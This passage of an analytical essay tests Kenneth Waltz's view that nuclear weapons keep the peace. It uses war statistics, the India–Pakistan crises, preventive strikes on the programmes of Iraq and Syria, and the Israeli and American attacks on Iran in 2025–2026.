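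The risk can also change over time. Craig argues that if states keep confronting each other with nuclear weapons for ever, an accident will eventually start a war, and that only a world government could remove the danger. Such a war is inevitable if the annual risk stays above some fixed level, however low, but it need not be if the risk keeps falling. Suppose nine states each start with a 0.1 per cent annual risk of a grave accident and learn enough to halve it every 25 years. The total chance of such an accident would never exceed about 28 per cent, however long they kept their weapons. The test tape of 1962 and the exercise data of 1979 suggest that states may learn more slowly than that, and each new nuclear state must start learning almost from the beginning.

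## Whether nuclear-armed states have fought less

Accidents would matter less if nuclear weapons had prevented enough wars to make up for them. Waltz's main evidence that they have is the absence of a general war among the great powers since 1945. The Second World War began 21 years after the first ended. By 1980, as Waltz pointed out, 35 years had passed without a third, despite decolonisation, the loosening of both alliances and many smaller wars, and the total is now 81 years.

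American and Chinese troops killed each other in large numbers in Korea between 1950 and 1953. If China counted as a great power then, the peace among great powers dates only from 1953. China had no nuclear weapons at the time, so the fighting isn't evidence against Waltz. Soviet pilots also fought American pilots over Korea, and both governments kept quiet about it, which somewhat supports him.

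Waltz credited both bipolarity and nuclear weapons for the peace between the great powers, and until 1991 nobody could separate their effects. Then the Soviet Union collapsed, which ended bipolarity but left the weapons, and no two great powers have gone to war in the 35 years since. This would be surprising if bipolarity had been the main cause of peace. But it isn't a clean test, because Waltz thought a world of several great powers was dangerous, and after 1991 there was only one. For about twenty years, no state would have had much hope of winning a war against the United States, with or without nuclear weapons.

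Other things also changed after 1945. Western Europe became democratic and tied its economies together, and the United States kept troops in Germany and Japan. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons had made little difference, because the great powers had already learned from the Second World War how destructive another one would be, and the winners were content with what they had. One objection is that they should have learned the same lesson from the First World War. Mueller thinks most of Europe did, and that another war would not have started without Hitler.

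*Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025) goes back to 1495 and finds that great-power wars in Western Europe were becoming rarer well before 1945, so nuclear deterrence is unlikely to be the only reason for the peace there. But the decline was in the number of wars, and it didn't prevent the two worst, the world wars. Nuclear weapons may still explain why there hasn't been a third. This is hard to test because every great power now has either nuclear weapons or an ally that does, so there is no great power without nuclear protection to compare them with.

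### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 77 years since. If nuclear war comes at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of avoiding it for 77 years is

e^(−77r).

This probability falls to 5 per cent when the annual risk, r, is about 3.9 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the record therefore excludes only annual risks above that. A risk of 3.9 per cent a year would mean an 86 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next 50 years.

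A record of 77 years without a nuclear war fits a lower annual risk only slightly better than a higher one. The chance of such a record is 46 per cent if the annual risk is 1 per cent, and 93 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. Somebody who found those two annual risks equally plausible in 1949 should now favour the lower one by only two to one. The difference matters a great deal, because over the next century the higher risk implies a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war and the lower one about 10 per cent.

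### Is the long peace unusual?

Statisticians have more data on conventional wars than on nuclear ones, because there have been many more of them. The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson thought that wars between states begin at random, at a steady average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law, in which most wars are small and a very few are gigantic. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019) tested both claims on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle, and found that both fit the data well.

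Power laws are deceptive because very large values are rare. Clauset calculates that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Somebody walking past them in random order would see mostly short people and might wrongly conclude that very tall people no longer existed.

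Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter of the 95 wars he studied, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could produce such a drop, he kept the dates of the wars, gave each one a size picked at random from the whole list, and repeated this many times. About 62 per cent of these simulated histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars. Under his model, the long peace would have to continue for about another century before it became statistically unusual, and there is a 43 per cent chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller gave a similar figure for this wait, 150 years, in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*

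The figure of 62 per cent allows the peaceful stretch to fall anywhere in the two centuries. Testing for a change in 1945 in particular is a narrower question. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, count 38 wars between states since 1946. If each had a one in four chance of being large, there would be only about a 6 per cent chance of five or fewer large wars. This suggests that something did change. But people usually pick 1945 because they know how peaceful the next decades were, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

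Similar confidence has been misplaced before. *Forecasting* (2020) reports Cirillo and Taleb's view that a few decades of relative peace are not statistically meaningful. It also quotes a Victorian writer who called nearly forty years of British peace, which the Crimean War had just ended, "a circumstance unparalleled".

Several later studies do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the sizes of all the wars, not just the largest, and concluded that the most likely date for a change was 1950. That is soon after the first Soviet bomb, but also soon after NATO was founded and the Cold War began. *Pi-Change* (2026), which includes civil wars, also finds evidence that large conflicts have become less deadly over the past 80 years, although its method starts from the expectation that something changed in 1914 and 1939. *Decline of war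 or end of positive check?* (2020) looks at the risk of dying in battle, which has apparently fallen since 1945. Clauset warns that dividing deaths by population nearly always produces a decline, because the population has grown so fast.

In Pacific Standard's *War May Be Closer Than We Think*, Clauset says that nuclear weapons have evidently not changed how often wars begin or how large they are. That may be true of wars in general, but Waltz's claim concerns wars between nuclear states, and only one of the 95 wars was between nuclear states. Nuclear weapons could have prevented several more such wars without changing the total much. Most of the prevented wars would have been very large, and there were too few wars of that size for anyone to notice that some were missing.

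A rough count of great-power wars gives Waltz more support. There were about eight between 1815 and 1945: the Crimean War, three wars over Italian and German unification, the Russo-Japanese War, a Soviet-Japanese border war in 1939, and the two world wars. At that rate, one every 16 years, the chance of none in the 73 years since the Korean armistice would be about 1 per cent. The true figure is higher because these wars came in clusters, but great powers have probably become less likely to fight each other. The count cannot show when or why this happened.

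### Comparing pairs of states

There has been only one long peace, so many researchers have looked at individual crises and pairs of states instead. Asal and Beardsley (2007), in *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior*, used a database of international crises and found that violence was milder when more of the states involved had nuclear weapons. War also became less likely as the number of nuclear states involved rose, even after they allowed for conventional strength. They did not conclude that adding nuclear states to a crisis would prevent war.

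A study of crises also doesn't show whether nuclear weapons affect how many crises occur. In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) examined this question for 1945 to 2000 and found little effect, though the opponents of nuclear states were slower to turn to violence.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of states throughout the world. He found that disputes and wars were more likely when only one state had nuclear weapons, and that the odds of war dropped steeply when both did. The second effect was implausibly large. According to Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, earlier work implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight.

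In *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing*, Bell and Miller (2013) trace the overestimate to a computational error. Models of this type can easily go wrong when one group has had no wars, because the odds of war in that group look like zero and the estimated effect can grow without limit. Using better methods, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor significantly more or less prone to small disputes. This isn't evidence that nuclear weapons make no difference, because even a large effect could be impossible to detect with so few cases.

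*No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) records only 44 pairs of nuclear states from 1954 to 2010, with a combined 1,115 years of observation, compared with more than 513,000 for pairs with no nuclear weapons. Only about 0.5 per cent of all these years contain any military dispute. Suppose a war began in one in ten of those dispute years. Ordinary pairs would then produce about half a war in 1,115 years, so neither zero wars nor one would be surprising.

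Twenty-five of the 44 pairs of nuclear-armed states had no disputes. On Bailo and Goldsmith's scale of conflict, five pairs account for more than four-fifths of the total, and India and Pakistan alone account for over a quarter. A researcher who classifies one war differently, or who dates Pakistan's bomb to its 1998 tests instead of 1990, can therefore get a different answer.

Ordinary pairs of states are also a poor comparison for nuclear-armed pairs. Most, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have little reason or ability to fight each other, whereas many states build nuclear weapons because they have dangerous enemies. Nuclear-armed pairs could therefore fight more than average even if the weapons restrained them.

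The same problem affects claims that nuclear weapons embolden their owners. Bell and Miller found more small disputes, though not more wars, between nuclear and non-nuclear states, apparently because nuclear states take on wider interests. Suh (2023) re-analysed their data in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, allowing for differences between pairs of states, and found that this result was not robust. The finding that other states are less likely to start conflicts with nuclear ones did hold up. This supports Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons protect their owners, but it doesn't show that the world has fewer wars, since an aggressor may choose a weaker victim instead.

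Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, found that new nuclear states are more likely to answer a military challenge with force or threats, and that their opponents are more likely to respond the same way to challenges from them. Both tendencies reverse as states gain experience with their weapons. This fits Waltz's view that states need time to learn, and is a good argument for his preference for weapons to spread slowly. But it also means that each new nuclear state probably goes through a dangerous period first.

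### The stability–instability paradox

Glenn Snyder, from whom Waltz took the phrase "balance of resolve", saw in the 1960s that safety from large wars might encourage small ones. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, either can start a minor conventional war without much fear. Snyder wrote that a stable nuclear balance "tends to destabilize the conventional balance", an idea now called the stability–instability paradox.

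Robert Jervis doubted that it would matter much, because a state that starts a small war can't be sure of keeping it small. The earlier worked example supports him, because the less an attacker stands to gain, the smaller the risk of retaliation needed to deter it. By Waltz's reasoning, governments should avoid small wars with nuclear states too.

In Robert Powell's model, which Bailo and Goldsmith describe, a weak state might gain from starting a conflict. A challenger decides how much conventional force to use. More force improves its chance of winning if the war stays limited, but also makes nuclear war more likely. The defender faces the same choice when it responds. If the defender has the bigger army but cares less about the disputed territory, it may decide that using its full strength is too dangerous. The weak state can then attempt something the defender's army would otherwise have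 deterred.

Snyder argues that small wars happen because nuclear war seems nearly impossible, while Powell argues that they happen because it seems possible enough to frighten the stronger side. Their accounts therefore conflict on whether safer arsenals would mean fewer small wars. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, sides with Snyder. In his model, conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Schram, in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, finds that the risk of accidental escalation may force states to keep larger conventional forces to deter an attack. That would help explain why Pakistan still has such a large army.

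Nuclear states can also fight through others. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, add indirect conflicts to the usual data and find them significantly more common between nuclear states. They think earlier studies had mixed results because those studies left indirect conflicts out. In a recent case, the United States and its allies have armed Ukraine against Russia since 2022 without going to war with Russia themselves. Waltz could call this a success for deterrence, but the fighting has killed far more soldiers than Clauset's threshold for a large war.

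Bailo and Goldsmith tested the paradox on three pairs of rivals. To estimate how much each pair would have fought without nuclear weapons, they used a weighted mixture of other rivals whose past conflicts had followed a similar pattern. Conflict between India and Pakistan rose well above the estimate after 1990. But conflict between China and India did not rise after India got the bomb, and conflict between North Korea and the United States was below the estimate after 2006, though the data cover only four years. China and India had another deadly clash in 2020, when at least 24 soldiers died in a Himalayan valley. The soldiers fought mostly with clubs and stones, because the two countries had agreed not to use firearms near the border.

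The result for India and Pakistan is the only one of the three that fits the paradox, and it is weaker than it looks. Egypt and Israel make up more than half of the artificial pair, and they had signed a peace treaty in 1979 for their own reasons. A rebellion also broke out in Indian Kashmir at the end of the 1980s, after a rigged election, just as Pakistan was acquiring the bomb. And any war with at least 1,000 deaths gets the top score on the scale, so the Kargil war of 1999 scores the same as the much larger war of 1971. If nuclear weapons make wars smaller, as Waltz claimed, this scale would not show it.

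### India and Pakistan

According to Avey's (2023) summary, the theory that nuclear weapons have transformed international politics implies that new nuclear states will behave much like the older ones. India and Pakistan, which had already fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, are the hardest test of this so far.

Pakistan started the Kargil war less than a year after it and India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Early in 1999, Pakistani soldiers posing as Kashmiri militants crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and took mountain posts that Indian troops had left for the winter. The posts overlooked an important Indian supply road. India discovered the soldiers in May and spent about two months retaking the heights. The Indian government ordered its forces not to cross the line, even though this meant attacking uphill against prepared positions. India counted 527 dead, and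 estimates of Pakistani deaths range from about 400 to several thousand.

The war ended after Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington on 4 July and President Clinton pressed him to withdraw. Bruce Riedel, one of Clinton's aides, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear missiles. Pervez Musharraf, who commanded Pakistan's army at the time, denied this.

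The 2019 crisis was much shorter. On 14 February a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir, and a militant group based in Pakistan claimed responsibility. Twelve days later Indian aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, India's first air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory since 1971. India said it had killed many militants, but satellite pictures showed little damage. Pakistan sent its own aircraft the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. In the confusion, Indian air defences shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing seven people. The crisis eased when Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, later wrote that each side had feared the other was preparing nuclear weapons, and that he had spent the night persuading them otherwise.

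In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani Kashmir, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. Over the next three days the two countries attacked each other with artillery, drones and missiles, and on 10 May India hit Pakistani air bases, including one close to the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear forces. If India had accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan that week, as it did in 2022, Pakistan could hardly have told it from an attack. President Trump announced a ceasefire later on 10 May and took credit for it, while India said the two armies had arranged it themselves. Pakistan reported just over 50 deaths and India fewer than 30, though India also claimed to have killed more than 100 militants.

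Waltz's best evidence comes from comparing the 1999 Kargil conflict with the war of 1965. Pakistan had no nuclear weapons in August 1965, when it sent thousands of infiltrators into Indian Kashmir. India responded the next month by invading Pakistan towards Lahore, and several thousand soldiers died. In 1999 Pakistan tried something similar, and India stayed on its own side of the Line of Control. Pakistan had therefore been willing to take such risks before it had the bomb, and what changed was India's response. India has also refrained from invading after other severe provocations. After gunmen attacked its parliament in December 2001, it mobilised several hundred thousand troops, kept them near the border for ten months and then sent them home. When gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, India did not attack. Waltz concluded from Kargil that deterrence does not firmly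 protect disputed areas but does limit the violence.

Bailo and Goldsmith describe a disagreement between Paul Kapur and Sumit Ganguly about why India held back in 1999. Kapur cites V. P. Malik, the head of India's army during the war, who said that political leaders wanted international support and thought restraint would win it. Ganguly finds this implausible because the Indian public was angry, an election was coming, and the government had few qualms about using force. He infers that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were the main reason, though he admits that no Indian leader has clearly said so. Bailo and Goldsmith think the evidence cannot settle the matter. Both explanations may be partly right, since other governments were so keen on restraint largely because the two countries had nuclear weapons.

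The number of wars is weak evidence either way. India and Pakistan fought three wars in the 43 years before 1990 and one, Kargil, in the 36 years since. At the earlier rate, we would expect two or three wars in the later period, but there would still be about a 29 per cent chance of one or none.

Waltz's supporters should worry most about how the fighting has changed. In 1999 India would not let its aircraft cross a ceasefire line. In 2019 it bombed one place in Pakistan, and in 2025 it attacked targets in Pakistan's most populous province and then Pakistani air bases. Each time India found that it could go further without a nuclear response. Snyder's paradox would lead one to expect this, although here the stronger country has exploited it as well as the weaker one. Deaths have stayed low compared with 1965 and 1971, so Waltz may still be right that fear of nuclear war limits the fighting.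 But neither government knows how far it can go before the other uses nuclear weapons, and India has been looking for Pakistan's limit by trial and error.

Waltz also expected frightened leaders to stop a war before it grew. Clauset and colleagues studied conflicts from 1946 to 2008 and found that annual deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold, or even a hundredfold, from one year to the next as to fall by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. Hardly any of these wars were between nuclear states, which may behave differently. The fighting of 2025 is weak evidence that they do, because it lasted only four days and Washington was pressing both sides to stop.

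## Attacks on nuclear programmes and the case of Iran

India and Pakistan hold back partly because each could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country still building its first bomb has no such protection, and its enemies know that attacking it later will be more dangerous. Even if Waltz is right that nuclear states leave one another alone, each new one must first get through this period. A war to stop a country from getting the bomb is one of the harms of nuclear spread, just as an accident would be.

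In 1981, Waltz assessed preventive strikes by dividing nuclear programmes into two stages. In the first, a country obviously cannot make a bomb yet. A rival can attack without fear of nuclear retaliation, but unless it destroys the country's whole potential, the country can start again. The attacker must then keep striking or occupy the country, either of which is difficult and costly. In the second stage, outsiders can't be sure whether the country already has a bomb. Egypt could not know whether Israel had zero, ten or twenty warheads. Even if it knew Israel had none, it would not know how many days Israel needed to assemble one. Waltz found preventive strikes on states that have or may have nuclear weapons "hard to imagine".

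On this view, early strikes are safe but achieve little, and late ones are too dangerous. But between these two stages, a country may know enough to rebuild whatever its enemies destroy, while those enemies are still fairly confident that it has no weapon. Iran was in this position in 2025.

Waltz thought that Israel's bombing of Iraq in June 1981 was the first preventive strike on a nuclear programme, but it was only the first in peacetime. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes Allied attacks from 1942 on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway that served Germany's programme, and an Iranian air raid in 1980 on the same Iraqi reactor that Israel later destroyed. Governments also came close to attacking other programmes. Kennedy considered attacking China's, and his options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. The Soviet Union asked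 for American help in destroying a South African plant. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, which India called off at the last minute. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk a war to stop North Korea. China, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all went on to build nuclear weapons.

### Iraq and Syria

Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. Within months, Waltz judged that the attack had made Arab states more determined to get nuclear weapons and more secretive about seeking them.

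Later research largely supports him. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. According to a summary of her work in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, the Iraqi effort had been drifting until then, and the reactor was poorly suited to making bombs. After the attack, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the site, as Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* recounts. The attack forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

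Defeat in the Gulf War of 1991 stopped Iraq's nuclear programme. American bombers missed some plants because nobody in Washington knew they existed, and United Nations inspectors had to find and dismantle what was left. This fits Waltz's claim that an attacker must keep coming back or take control of the country. His claim that a strike would only delay a determined state was too mild, because Israel's strike seems to have made a half-hearted Iraq determined to get a bomb. However, Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran at the time, so Saddam might have wanted a bomb whatever Israel did.

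Syria is a harder case for Waltz. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar, which Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. President George W. Bush had refused an Israeli request that the United States bomb it because he expected "severe blowback", but there was hardly any. According to Fuhrmann, few leaders condemned Israel, and Syria bulldozed the ruins. Syria is not known to have tried again.

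Civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, and Islamic State captured the area around the reactor site in 2014. If Israel had not bombed the reactor, the Syrian government might have had to guard plutonium during the war. Waltz expected few unstable governments to start a nuclear programme, but Syria looked stable in 2007.

The two cases may have turned out differently because Syria had less to rebuild with. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a country with a single plant and few experts may find it too expensive to start again and may struggle to find another supplier. A country that can already make its own nuclear fuel can rebuild sooner, and its scientists and officials have an interest in doing so. She warned in 2011 that attacking Iran, whose leaders did not seem to have agreed on building a bomb, could lead them to build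 one faster. This is only a plausible hypothesis, because there have been so few attacks.

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks had less effect, often because the attackers missed or did not know where to aim. The successful attackers struck long before the threat was imminent, when an attack is also hardest to justify under international law.

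Waltz treated delay as nearly worthless, but it can be valuable if circumstances change in the meantime. After Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, Iraq invaded Kuwait and Syria fell into civil war. None of Israel's neighbours has built a bomb in the 45 years since the strike on Osirak, the Iraqi reactor.

### When a late strike makes sense

Waltz was confident that nobody would attack a state that might already have a bomb. An extension of the earlier worked example shows what this depends on. L is again the harm from nuclear retaliation, and C the harm from holding back, which here means living with a nuclear-armed rival. Let d be the share of C that an attack would remove, so that d is 1 if the attack ends the programme for good and lower if it only buys time. Ignoring every other cost, attacking makes sense if the chance of nuclear retaliation is below

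dC / (L − (1 − d)C).

With L still at 1,000, a government that agrees with Waltz might see a nuclear-armed rival as a nuisance and set C at 10. It should attack only if the chance of retaliation is below one in a hundred, or below about one in five hundred if the attack would remove only a fifth of the danger. For a government that sets C at 500, the corresponding thresholds are one in two, as before, and one in six.

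Waltz's argument about late strikes is therefore most persuasive to governments that already accept his view that they could live with a nuclear rival, but the governments most likely to attack don't accept it. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps looked at every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found little sign that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation held states back. Governments were more likely to attack if they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive.

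The danger therefore varies among new nuclear states. Fuhrmann finds that the targets have usually had a history of violent conflict with the attacker, and that all the non-nuclear states attacked were undemocratic. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. The only state that might have bombed Britain's programme in the early 1950s was the Soviet Union, which had to fear American nuclear weapons.

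### "Why Iran Should Get the Bomb"

By 2012 Iran could enrich uranium, the United States and the European Union were tightening sanctions, and Israel was considering an attack. In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*, Waltz (2012) argued that a nuclear-armed Iran would probably be the best possible outcome, not the worst, as most Western commentators thought.

Waltz thought the crisis could end in three ways. Sanctions and diplomacy might persuade Iran to stop seeking a bomb, but he considered this unlikely, because North Korea had built one despite sanctions and further pressure might make Iran feel even less safe. Iran might stop just short of a bomb but keep the ability to build one quickly, as Japan can. America and Europe might accept this, but Israel would not. This ability would frighten Israel less than an actual bomb, so Israel would continue its sabotage and assassinations, and Iran might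 decide that only a bomb would protect it. The third possibility was that Iran would test a weapon and other countries would learn to live with it, as they had with every previous nuclear state.

Waltz blamed the crisis mainly on Israel's nuclear monopoly in the region. "Power, after all, begs to be balanced," he wrote. Israel had bombed Iraq and Syria to keep its monopoly, but each successful strike made its enemies more eager to find a way to prevent the next one. He expected that once Iran had even a small arsenal, it and Israel would deter each other and the Middle East would become more stable. He recommended dropping the sanctions.

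Waltz's best precedent was an agreement between India and Pakistan, in force since 1991, not to attack each other's nuclear plants. India had planned to bomb Kahuta in the 1980s but gave up the idea once Pakistan could retaliate. He also wrote that the two countries had kept the peace since the agreement, but they fought the Kargil war in 1999.

Waltz thought Iran's rulers were "perfectly sane ayatollahs" who wanted to survive. They had threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, but did not try to close it when Europe announced an oil embargo in January 2012. He also doubted that they would give a bomb to terrorists, because the United States might trace it back to them and because no government can fully control the groups it sponsors.

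Waltz's argument about other countries in the region is harder to accept. He pointed out that Israel's bomb had not started an arms race in the 1960s, and concluded that Iran's would not start one either. But he also held that Israel's bomb had made its enemies want their own. By that reasoning, Saudi Arabia might want a bomb to balance Iran's. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, has said that it would get one "as soon as possible" if Iran did. Waltz was also surprised that a rival to Israel had taken so long to emerge. Part of the explanation may be that Israel's attacks on nuclear programmes worked better than he acknowledged.

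### Replies to the essay

In CNAS's *Iran and the Bomb* (2012), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, agreed with Waltz that the United States and Israel could probably deter Iran from using a nuclear weapon or giving one to terrorists. But he called Waltz "dead wrong" to think that the bomb would make Iran behave more responsibly. Recent research suggested that new nuclear states were often more reckless in smaller conflicts, and Iran was already backing armed groups across the region.

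Waltz still thought, as he had in 1981, that the bomb makes its owner more careful, and he cited Mao's China, which he said became less warlike after its first nuclear test. Yet Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol in March 1969, which led to the Soviet threats of nuclear attack later that year. Kahl's worry and Waltz's forecast could both be right, because Iran could take more risks and still avoid a nuclear war.

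The National Interest's *Waltz and Iranian Nukes* agrees with Waltz that Israel was more of a problem than Iran in the crisis, but attributes the region's instability less to Israel's nuclear monopoly than to its superiority in conventional weapons. It also questions whether anyone could assume that Iran wanted a bomb. The point about conventional weapons is a good correction to Waltz's diagnosis but does little to weaken his remedy, since weaker states often want nuclear weapons to make up for a rival's stronger conventional forces.

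Others doubted that Iran's leaders weigh the consequences of their actions as other rulers do. According to a reply in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, Waltz may be right that they do, but given their ideology he was asking Israel to take an imprudent risk. Israelis would suffer if he was wrong. This is a reasonable objection to staking a country's safety on a theory, but it would be stronger if the critics had also considered the risks of trying to stop Iran by force.

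### From agreement to war

Diplomacy did better at first than Waltz had expected. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and close inspections in return for relief from sanctions. It gave up most of its enriched uranium, and the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from a few months to about a year. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, although Iran was complying, and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that weapon designers prefer. The agreement did not persuade Iran to give up the option of a bomb, but it did not last long enough to show whether Iran would have kept complying.

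Iran was then in the second of Waltz's three situations, just short of a bomb. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) examines what Iran gained from that position after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. By then Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb within weeks. It openly expanded its enrichment, and its officials threatened for the first time to build a bomb if Israel crossed certain lines. This seems to have made the United States more cautious at first in responding to attacks by Iran's allies.

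During 2024 Israel badly weakened those allies, and Iran's missiles proved less effective than its leaders had hoped. The nuclear programme now seemed more likely to draw an attack than to deter one. Iran worked quietly on turning its uranium into a weapon while trying to calm its enemies, but it did not rush to finish one. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Iran arguably met all the conditions under which an unfinished bomb ought to deter an attack, but its programme led to one instead. Waltz had foreseen this weakness when he called such virtual arsenals "at best a shaky deterrent".

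Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, while Iran was still negotiating with the United States, which joined the attack nine days later. The campaign lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running. Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, about a fourth plant, at Isfahan, only the day before Israel attacked. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began.

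A much larger war began on 28 February 2026, again during negotiations. The first American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies in the Gulf, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel bombed nuclear facilities again. The war has killed thousands of people. Neither a ceasefire in April nor a memorandum in June ended it, and there was still no settlement in December.

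Iran's decision to block the strait bears on Waltz's claim that its rulers were cautious. In 2012 they had a great deal to lose by closing it, and they kept it open. By the time they closed it in 2026, they had less to lose, because their enemies had killed their leader and said they wanted to replace the regime. Rulers who weighed what they stood to lose could have made both decisions. But Waltz assumed that nobody would push a nuclear state that far, and the United States and Israel might not stop in time if Iran had a bomb they did not know about.

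### What is left of Iran's programme

Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the programme survives. The IAEA's last estimate, which dates from the day Israel first attacked, was that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In September 2026 the agency could not establish the stock's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). In November it still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether the plant held nuclear material. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that inspectors had visited only one site in the previous three months, the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

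People disagree about what the bombing achieved. The Cipher Brief's *Hyping Nuclear Threats Is Counterproductive* holds that it contained the threat, though with much greater losses than under the 2015 agreement. Stanford FSI's *The JCPOA was flawed, but it bought time* argues that the damage is only temporary, because Iran has shown that it can rebuild quickly. It is hard to call the threat contained while nobody can find the uranium. Iran also has the knowledge to start again, and CFR's *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* predicts that it will use many small workshops, which are easier to hide. But Iran has apparently not built a bomb in the year and a half since the first attack, so the strikes have at least not led it to build one quickly.

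The attacks may have made Iran's leaders keener to have a bomb. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* records that Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei and former defence minister, said in October 2025 that he would support building a bomb if he could go back to the 1990s. Press TV's *Nuclear deterrence* (2026) quotes Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, as saying that leaders were debating whether to keep their pre-war nuclear doctrine but had made "no new decision". Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which has an interest in making the threat sound real. Still, Waltz predicted roughly this outcome in 2012 if Iran stopped short of a bomb and Israel kept attacking.

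### Seeking a bomb and having one

The attacks on Iran are strong evidence that seeking a bomb can be disastrous. They also make preventive attacks on states that might have a bomb easier to imagine than Waltz thought in 1981, at least when the attacker knows its enemy well. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked a country whose highly enriched uranium had been missing for eight months. Iran could have used some of it in a crude bomb without enriching it further. The attackers presumably trusted their spies, who knew enough to find Iran's supreme leader. Waltz assumed much poorer intelligence when he pictured Egypt guessing at the size of Israel's arsenal.

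The attacks can't show directly what would have happened if Iran had already had nuclear weapons. Waltz's admirers think it obvious that Iran would not have been attacked. The Libertarian Institute's *A Nuclear Iran Isn't America's Problem* finds "urgent clarity" in his essay and blames Israel's nuclear monopoly for emboldening the country. CFR's *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* offers the lesson that "those who have the bomb do not get bombed".

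Taken literally, that is false. Iran has repeatedly fired missiles at Israel since 2024, and in 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, though they missed. India bombed Pakistani air bases in 2025. North Korea, which the United States has not attacked since its first nuclear test in 2006, is a better example. But in 1994, before North Korea had tested a bomb, its artillery could reach Seoul, and fear of a terrible conventional war had already helped to deter the United States from attacking.

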